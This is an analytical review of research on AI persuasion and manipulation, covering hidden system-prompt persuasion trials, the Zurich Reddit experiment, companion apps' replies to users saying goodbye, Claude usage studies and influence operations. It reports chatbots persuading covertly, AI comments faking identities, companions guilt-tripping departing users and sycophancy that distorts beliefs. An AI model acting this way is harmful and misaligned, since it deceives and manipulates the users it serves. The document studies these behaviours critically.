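The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade the real poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected about 60% of those that had succeeded. The same persuader would therefore look much more effective when tested on Gemini than on GLM. Using several models would not necessarily help, because they agreed with one another much more than with people.

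People and models also responded to different things, although both found longer replies and replies with links more persuasive. People were more likely to be persuaded by replies that brought in new material, whereas the models favored replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Underweighting emotional appeals is a particular problem for research on manipulation, since several manipulative cues work on emotions.

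Some of the disagreement may come from the data, since a poster may not read every reply or may forget to mark one that changed their mind. Human readers might also find it hard to predict how a stranger would react. Even so, a score this close to chance gives little reason to use a model in place of a person.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) examines how beliefs change during a conversation. Participants debated with GPT-5 and rated their belief after each of its messages. About half barely changed their ratings, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back.

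The researchers then tested a deliberately bad persuader on simulated people. It only named the proposition and repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". An ordinary language model playing a person changed its belief more in response to these assertions than to GPT-5's arguments. On a proposition about internet censorship, the assertions raised its belief from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3%.

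Moore and colleagues built a simulator that was meant to behave more realistically. It keeps a small network of linked beliefs, such as "short videos reduce attention span" and "social media are making people stupid", each with a probability. A language model splits the persuader's message into separate claims, and each claim raises or lowers the probabilities of the beliefs it relates to. How much they change depends on how relevant the claim is and on whether the simulated person responds to logic, emotion or authority. The language model then writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

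The choice of simulator changed the ranking of persuaders. Bare assertion came second out of six against an ordinary simulated person, ahead of four leading models, but last against the belief network.

The belief network's resemblance to people is less clear. GPT-5.4 rated the network's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for ordinary simulated people, but these ratings again depend on a language model's output. In a small test of how well each simulator reproduced the belief changes of real participants, the average errors were nearly the same, at 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for the ordinary model. Because GPT-5 was the persuader in all the human conversations, the study cannot show how people would respond to bare assertion, though it would be surprising if it worked as well.

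Simulated people can also change what the persuader writes. Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with language models as participants, varying how well informed and how compliant they were. The share of replies with a manipulative cue rose from 30.3% with real people to 64.5% with simulated ones when the prompt asked for manipulation, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when Gemini had only a covert goal. The researchers attribute the increase to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Another possible reason is that they could prompt Gemini more aggressively when no real people could be harmed.

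With simulated people, the instruction to manipulate still produced far more cues, and fear, guilt and othering were still the most common. When the researchers told Gemini only to help the simulated person decide, the rate was 1.9%, so the judge was not flagging everything. Simulated people therefore seem good enough for comparing how two prompts or two models behave, but not for estimating how often a cue will appear in real conversations. They seem even less suited to estimating how many people will change their minds.

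### Tests before release and safety frameworks

Developers have begun to use such tests when they release a model. Google published some results from the DeepMind experiments in Gemini 3 Pro's model card, which summarizes how the model works and how it performed in tests, and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, which deals with severe risks. The later paper added the counts of manipulative cues but does not set a score above which Google would hold a model back. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework also lists persuasion and manipulation as one of seven areas of risk.

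The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers harmful manipulation and, according to Akbulut and colleagues, defines it mainly by its outcomes. Benchmarks that count tactics cannot measure those outcomes, and benchmarks that use simulated people measure them poorly, so a developer would need human participants to test for them properly.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, in April 2025. The first version of the framework had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from "low" to "critical". OpenAI said it would instead deal with the risk through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

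Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's term for a possible severe risk that it studies but does not yet track. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the framework's first version, since similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

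OpenAI's approach has some merit. A framework of this kind needs a threshold, and the DeepMind results varied so much between subjects and countries that it is hard to say where to set one. Many influence campaigns also depend on fake accounts and websites, which a company can investigate. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described how the company had banned accounts promoting a fake think tank.

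But an investigation begins only after people have started using the model, and is meant to find people who misuse it, so it would probably miss a model that had itself learned to use guilt on ordinary customers. The Model Spec can forbid that behaviour, but someone still has to test whether the model behaves that way.

OpenAI still uses the framework to decide what safeguards a model needs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. Since the 2025 revision, a high score for persuasion has not triggered any such requirement.

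## Field experiments in everyday use

In ordinary use, people open a chatbot to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet, so a company that wanted to change their politics would have to wait for a chance to bring the subject up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot to find out how persuasive one can be under those conditions.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and had the usual features of a commercial product, such as web search and voice. Participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. For the first four weeks, everyone had an ordinary version and earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would know and trust the chatbot before any persuasion began.

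In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the researchers added a hidden instruction to the chatbot's system prompt to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone). The chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, for instance when someone asked about jobs or taxes. A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. The other two groups had a conversation about autumn instead.

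Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla chose basic income to give the chatbot a good chance of persuading people. Many Americans have no settled opinion on it, and it is relevant to everyday questions about money and work. An AI company might also want to promote it as a response to job losses caused by AI.

| Shift towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
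|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income | 0.034 SD (interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Position on payments of $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (17 to 25) |

The eight-week effect, a shift of one percentage point, barely passed the preregistered statistical test and could be due to chance. Surveys in each of the first seven weeks found no effect and no sign that one was building.

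### Exposure

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter the subject of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on its home page. They did this for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income at least once to 60% of the hidden-persuasion group. That group held about 92,000 conversations, or 65 per person, and basic income came up in about 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person.

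An average over the whole group includes people who never encountered the argument, so it understates the effect on those who did. To correct for this, the researchers divided the effect by the difference that the hidden instruction made to exposure. Among people who answered the final survey, it raised the share who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% because some mentions did not argue that side. If the instruction had no effect on people who never heard the argument, the whole effect came from the 51%:

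effect on those who heard the argument = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

That is still only about a fifth of the 0.36 SD from one open conversation. If the people who heard the argument had moved as much as those in the open conversation, the average for the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD, more than five times what the researchers found. The rarity of exposure therefore explains only part of the gap, and the chatbot was also less persuasive than an open conversation among the people it reached.

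One likely reason is that the hidden arguments were so short. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The timing of the surveys may also have contributed, because people rated their views immediately after the open conversation but days or weeks after most of the hidden arguments. Some of the effect had probably faded by then, as it did in the British survey experiments.

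A later analysis fits this explanation. Among people who had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect adjusted for exposure was 0.14 SD. With a seven-day window, it was 0.09 SD. This comparison is only suggestive, because people who happened to discuss money the day before a survey may differ from others. But part of the tenfold gap between hidden and open persuasion may be due to how fresh the conversation was in people's memory when they were surveyed.

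The experiment found no sign that repeated persuasive conversations persuaded people more. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion they would offer. The third of the group with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but was no more persuaded. This is weak evidence against an effect of repetition, because even if each conversation had added equally to the total effect, the expected difference between those thirds would have been only about 0.03 SD, too small for the experiment to detect.

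The models themselves were able to persuade people, since a single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude in a separate test on a survey panel. A hidden instruction could also change opinions when the subject was sure to come up. In the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and had almost vanished by the final survey.

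### What users noticed

Although the campaign was restrained, people in the hidden-persuasion group agreed slightly more than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was about 0.13 points on a five-point scale and only narrowly reached statistical significance. Trust in the chatbot and the number of messages people sent did not detectably change.

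The open conversation made people feel more strongly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. This effect was 1.55 SD, about twelve times that of the hidden campaign, and the open conversation also moved opinion about ten times as far. Hiding the campaign therefore reduced suspicion and persuasion by roughly the same proportion.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla list limits to their study in both directions. Several features made persuasion easier than usual. Basic income is an obscure issue with supporters in both parties, so they would expect smaller effects on a more polarised subject or in a prominent election. They also paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and changed the platform to create more openings.

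Other features of the study may have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The company could train the model to persuade instead of relying on a system prompt, or have it draw on biased sources. Its users might have trusted the chatbot for years instead of four weeks. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them on guard. A company's chatbot could also raise politics more often, as xAI's Grok did in May 2025, or tilt its answers on many issues at once, but users and outside auditors would notice either more easily.

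The experiment is good evidence that a few lines in a system prompt can't quietly transform public opinion. It doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter in a close election, because the interval for the yes-or-no question runs up to 3.7 percentage points. However, in few elections does one side have a chatbot with millions of users.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, following John Zaller's 1992 book on public opinion. A person must receive a message before they can accept it. The average effect on a population is the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its effect on those people. That share is 100% in survey experiments because every participant is given the message, but a campaign has to pay to raise it.

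Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what both steps would cost. They first ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. In one, a chatbot using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each argued that illegal immigrants should be allowed to pay the lower university fees charged to state residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. In the other, which covered three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

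The researchers then tried to recruit people for conversations outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people wrote at least one message to it. That is $3.63 per conversation, or $3.68 after adding five cents for running the model. If each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, 20 conversations produce one additional supporter:

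cost per persuaded voter = $3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

For comparison, they used video advertisements that YouTube viewers cannot skip. Campaign professionals said these cost $50 per 1,000 views, or five cents per view. Survey participants had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention, but YouTube viewers are less likely to watch or pay attention. The researchers therefore assumed that an advertisement on YouTube would have only 1% of its effect in the survey, or 0.05 percentage points. Dividing five cents by 0.0005 gives $100.

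| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, recruiting through Meta | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, recruiting through Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, recruiting from a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the journal version reached almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75 per persuaded voter. A "persuaded voter" here is an additional person who supports a policy in a survey, which may not change anyone's vote.

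The chatbot's cost advantage depends almost entirely on the assumption that only 1% of the advertisement's survey effect would survive outside a survey, while all of the chatbot's would. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the advertisement's effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. If their other figures are kept the same, using 14% lowers the cost of advertising from about $100 per voter to about $7. Advertising becomes cheaper than all of the chatbot methods once the share that survives exceeds about 2%.

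A smaller discount for chatbots is reasonable, since someone who clicks on an invitation and starts typing is already paying attention. But applying no discount is hard to defend, because the researchers noticed that people from the survey panel were more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. If a conversation also kept only 14% of its effect, a voter recruited through Meta would cost over $500.

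Newer models would lower the chatbot's cost somewhat. In the later experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, chatbots raised support about one and a half times as much as an advertisement on the same immigration policy. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, the chatbot's cost would fall from $74 to about $49, a much smaller change than the assumption about discounts makes.

Recruiting enough people is also difficult. The survey panel had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 supporters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the offer of a $1 reward, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters. A campaign might get fewer, because people may respond more readily to a university.

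These prices apply to a campaign that has to buy people's attention. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has that attention, and adding an instruction to the system prompt costs almost nothing. As in the eight-week experiment, the company is limited by how often users raise a suitable subject and how many users it is willing to annoy.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

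Unlike participants in the eight-week experiment, the people in an earlier field experiment had not agreed to take part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where people award a delta to replies that change their view.

The team described its method in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The software randomly assigned each suitable post to one of three versions of the AI. A generic version saw only the post. A personalised version also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third was GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the system wrote 16 replies and a language model compared them in a knockout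 tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and the winning reply usually appeared within an hour.

According to the draft, 18% of the personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of the generic comments, 9% of those from the fine-tuned model and 3% of those by ordinary users. The team concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, and placed the personalised version in the top 1% of the forum's users.

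The comments relied heavily on invented experience. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) found that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. About 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or nationality, and 65% appealed to personal experience. A language model has no such experiences, so these claims were deceptive and the comments were manipulative by almost any definition. We therefore cannot credit any success they had to good arguments alone.

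### Condemnation and withdrawal

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators informed the forum's members on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and nobody there had consented to take part. The CMV Mod Team also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values-based" arguments that the university's ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. Alpert and Adams (2025) report in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* that the researchers falsely told the models in their instructions that the users had given informed consent.

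The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment. They argued that the subject was important to society, that the forum's users had asked for opposing arguments, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the damage to the forum, which depends on members trusting that they are talking to people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes both.

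The claim that consent would have made the study impossible is somewhat convincing for a public forum, where a notice to all members would have changed how they read every comment. The later eight-week experiment offers a partial solution, since its participants agreed in advance that they might encounter persuasive information without being told the subject or the method. However, they had already signed up for a study, and forum members would first have to be asked to take part in one.

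The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. At first it said that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced that it was making legal demands. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said its ethics committee had warned the team that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but could not enforce them. The researchers decided not to publish, and the university told Research Live that they did so of their own accord (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

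### Why the Reddit figures carry little weight

The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three versions of the AI, but compared all three with whatever comments ordinary users had chosen to write, including careless ones. The software also skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The AI's lead over human users could therefore reflect differences in the posts or in the effort behind the comments, although the draft reports that the speed of the AI's replies does not explain it. Only the comparisons among the AI versions were randomised, and they showed no detectable advantage for the personalised version over the generic one, in line with most research on tailoring from demographic data.

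The researchers also discarded more than half of the 1,061 posts the AI had commented on, because the users who wrote them later deleted them. This left 478. If people who had changed their minds were more likely to leave their posts up, excluding deleted posts would inflate the success rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of about 8%. That total includes comments that the draft left out, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the difference shows how much the success rate depends on which comments are counted.

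A delta is a crude measure of persuasion. Nobody rated their opinion before and after, and a poster can award a delta for a single good point or out of politeness. Unlike most people reading social media, ChangeMyView posters have also invited others to change their minds. Alpert and Adams add that the researchers did not control for bots and trolls, so some of the posters whom the AI persuaded may also have been AI.

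According to the draft, users never voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments. This is a little less striking because Reddit itself removed 21 of the 34 accounts, though the exact order of events is unclear. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that the released archive does not record which version of the AI wrote which comment, so other researchers cannot use it to settle most of these questions.

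## Evidence from systems in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers set up or instructed the chatbot themselves. Records of ordinary use come from products as companies run them. Chat logs show what people ask for and what they get, audits of commercial apps show how the apps behave, and case reports describe detected misuse. These records generally lack a randomly assigned control group, so they are better for measuring how often something happens than how it affects people.

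### Persuasion without an instruction to persuade

A chatbot may use persuasive techniques even if nobody has told it to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) tried to measure how often this happens in everyday conversations, using simulations instead of real logs. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into opening questions. A language model played the user in 15 styles, such as arguing or venting, and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, played the assistant. They ran each combination of question, style and assistant once with an instruction to persuade and once without, for 6,000 conversations in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five assistant models, then checked the assistants' replies for 40 techniques.

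Without the instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique. The list includes logical appeals, which appeared in 69% of replies, so almost any chatbot that gives a reason for its advice would be counted as using a technique. Threats, one of the few plainly unfair techniques on the list, did not appear.

For comparison, 63% of 372 highly rated Reddit comments on the same posts contained a persuasion technique. People used logical appeals a third as often as the models did, and relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. Length may explain some of the gap, since a long reply has room for more techniques than a short comment.

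When the models were instructed to persuade, logical appeals rose by about 8 percentage points, while prompts for the user to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to 4%. Without that instruction, the models offered encouragement in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall. Poungpeth and colleagues worry that so much affirmation could confirm harmful beliefs. Their study used simulated users, so they could not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

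### Political conversations with Claude

Logs of real conversations can at least show how often people give a chatbot an opportunity to influence their politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by the newsletter Free Systems, uses data Anthropic released for April and May.

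| Period in 2026 | What counted | Share of US conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | Politics and public records as the main topic | about 0.5% |
| One week before mid-October | Any mention of politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Same week | Specifically about elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Same week | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Same week | Breaking Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% |
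| Election Day | Any mention of politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
| Election Day | Specifically about elections or voting | more than 5% |

The estimated share of political use varies more than tenfold depending on how "political" is defined, so a single figure means little without its definition. The smallest shares also rest on very few conversations. Even if all 250,000 conversations were American, 0.01% would be 25 conversations and 0.002% would be five.

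The Free Systems analysis also found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. It recounts a *New York Times* story from July about voters who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them out. Judging by the logs, such voters were rare, at least before the autumn.

Elections increase political use of AI systems. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of conversations that were political rose by about 0.1 percentage points relative to 22 states that voted later. By Election Day, the share of conversations about elections or voting was about ten times its level in the October figures.

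People were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide on judges and ballot measures than on prominent contests. If chatbots influence votes, they are likely to do so in decisions like these, because few voters have a firm opinion of a local judge, campaigns spend little on informing them, and the person has asked for help. But the logs record only the conversations, not their effect on votes. Someone who asked about a judge might have voted the same way after reading a leaflet, or skipped that part of the ballot.

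### Signs of lost independent judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for three patterns suggesting that users might be losing their independent judgement. In the first, the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, for example when the chatbot agrees that the government is stalking them. In the second, the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person. In the third, the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write in each message to that partner. Claude graded every relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" on each pattern.

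Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate signs of one of the patterns, compared with less than 1% of those on software, which made up around 40% of use. Sharma and colleagues point out that even a small share can mean many conversations. At this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

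In these conversations, the chatbot mostly agreed with what users already believed rather than wearing down their resistance, and users came back for more agreement. It seldom invented information. Such agreement, known as sycophancy, can impair someone's reasoning even if the chatbot has no goal of its own.

The researchers found stronger evidence of harm in fewer conversations. In about 720 conversations (0.048%), users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In about 270 (0.018%), users had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values. Typically, they had sent a message it drafted and then regretted it.

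Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot. This is reasonable, but grading errors could also make the figures too high. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of the human grade, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%.

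User ratings are a poor way to detect the problem. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings dropped only when people regretted an action. A company that trained its model directly on such ratings could therefore reward the behaviour. The researchers also tested a preference model, a system that scores replies during training, on prompts designed to bring out the problem. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not make the behaviour much more or less common.

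The signs became more frequent in rated conversations during 2025. Changes in the models could explain the increase, but so could changes in who leaves ratings or in how much people are willing to confide.

Outsiders cannot easily check findings like these. Anthropic (2026) has let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR ask their own questions about its usage data, but they received only categories and totals, not the conversations. A badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if researchers ask it to name one in each. Claude's written summaries also tend to favor the most negative interpretation. Sharma and colleagues avoided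 forcing Claude to find problems by including a "none" grade, but the negative tendency in its summaries is a reason to trust their vivid descriptions of typical cases less than their counts.

### Companion apps and the goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many earn more when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o, acting as the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

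Manipulative replies followed 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none. The widely quoted 37% is the average of the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. Both averages give every app equal weight however many people use it, so neither is the share of real users' farewells that receive a manipulative reply.

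The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included acting hurt, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing physical restraint, as in "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\*". De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms actively exploit the moment when users say goodbye. The audit is good evidence of how the apps behave, but weaker evidence of what their makers intended. On several apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character may act possessively because someone wrote it to be possessive.

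Users said goodbye to the chatbot in between 11.5% and 23% of conversations in three other datasets. If users of the five apps said goodbye about as often, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a farewell.

The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six randomly assigned replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

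| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye (control) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hinting at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begging the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The paper's headline finding is that such replies increase engagement "by up to 14×". The ratio is so large mainly because people who got a polite goodbye hardly wrote anything. In absolute terms, the most effective reply kept people for 82 extra seconds.

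Curiosity explained why the hint worked, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other replies. Enjoyment and guilt had no measurable explanatory role. Three quarters of a sample of people who wrote back repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, even when the chatbot had described grabbing them. Begging, the most obvious appeal to guilt, was the least effective. In the Google DeepMind experiments, conversations with appeals to guilt also tended to produce less change.

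Prolonging chats this way may also harm the company. In a further experiment, manipulative replies made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. However, participants were only stating their intentions after a short chat with an unfamiliar companion. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might react much more or much less strongly.

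### Grok, influence operations and fraud

Case reports cover events that researchers could not get ethical approval to stage. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

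People noticed quickly because the replies made no sense in context. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have stayed in place much longer. The episode shows how easily a change to one prompt can reach a large audience, but not whether anyone came to believe the claim.

Influence operations use AI to run fake accounts or write their posts, usually while hiding who is behind them. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to manage more than 100 fake political accounts for clients in several countries. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. In June 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably of Russian origin, that had used ChatGPT to write German posts about that year's federal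 election. The operation's account on X had about 27,000 followers.

Both companies measured reach, which is necessary for persuasion but doesn't show that anyone was persuaded. Some followers may be fake, others may scroll past, and those who read a post may already agree with it. An operation that aims for long-term contact instead of viral posts could also have more effect than one would expect from its modest reach.

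Outcomes are easier to measure in fraud. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated imitations of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the original message until the call. This manipulation by deception succeeded, but the $25 million does not measure how much AI contributed, because criminals were impersonating executives by email long before they could imitate them on video.

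Reported cases show that people attempt influence operations and how they go about it, but counting the cases does not measure their effect. Suppose a company reports 10 operations one year and 20 the next. The number of operations may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators or started to report smaller cases. An operation involving a single account that nobody read also counts the same as one that reached millions. The count omits operations that investigators missed, which may well be the more skilful ones. To estimate the effect of an operation, someone would have to know what the audience would have believed without it.

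### How people judge campaigns that use AI

A campaign may lose support if people resent its use of a chatbot, even if the chatbot persuades them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each person read about a campaign that wanted to contact them about a political issue they considered important. The descriptions varied in whether a human or an AI chatbot would make contact and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

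In both countries, people judged contact by AI less acceptable than contact by a human. They saw it as a greater threat to their freedom to form their own opinions and expected less benefit from it. They were also more inclined to avoid future campaign contact and thought worse of the organisation responsible. People judged openly persuasive contact more negatively in the same ways than contact meant to inform, whether it came from a human or an AI.

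The researchers did not find the same consistent AI penalty for the sixth outcome, willingness to take part in the conversation. This casts some doubt on their suggestion that disapproval may limit how many people such systems can reach. People may dislike a practice and still reply, as they do with telephone surveys.

The participants judged a description rather than a conversation they had had, and the description stated that the contact was an AI and what its purpose was. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch defend this design by arguing that most people will learn about political chatbots from the news and that new laws increasingly require disclosure. But the result gives an unscrupulous campaign a reason to hide its use of AI, since people can't penalise AI use they don't know about.

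### Why large laboratory effects are hard to find in the world

There is no apparent swing among voters towards the positions chatbots favour, even though chatbots can shift opinions by around ten points in a few minutes in laboratory studies and ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, that changing a view they already hold is harder still, and that these difficulties should keep the effects small for the foreseeable future.

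The usage figures support his claim about attention. Outside election periods, only about one Claude conversation in 200 is mainly about politics, and users ask for a recommendation in few of those. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot had both users and a hidden instruction to persuade them, but it moved opinion by only about one point.

The reply is that successful covert influence would leave little to see. Under the sample-size formula used earlier for personalisation experiments, a pollster who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in support for a policy would need about 40,000 people in each of two polls:

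16 × (50 ÷ 1)² = 40,000

Here 50 is roughly the standard deviation, in percentage points, of answers to a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly split. Most polls survey one or two thousand people. A larger poll might detect the change, but could not show whether a chatbot, a newspaper or the price of petrol had caused it. The people affected are also unlikely to report it, because users who had adopted false beliefs in conversation with Claude rated those conversations better than average.

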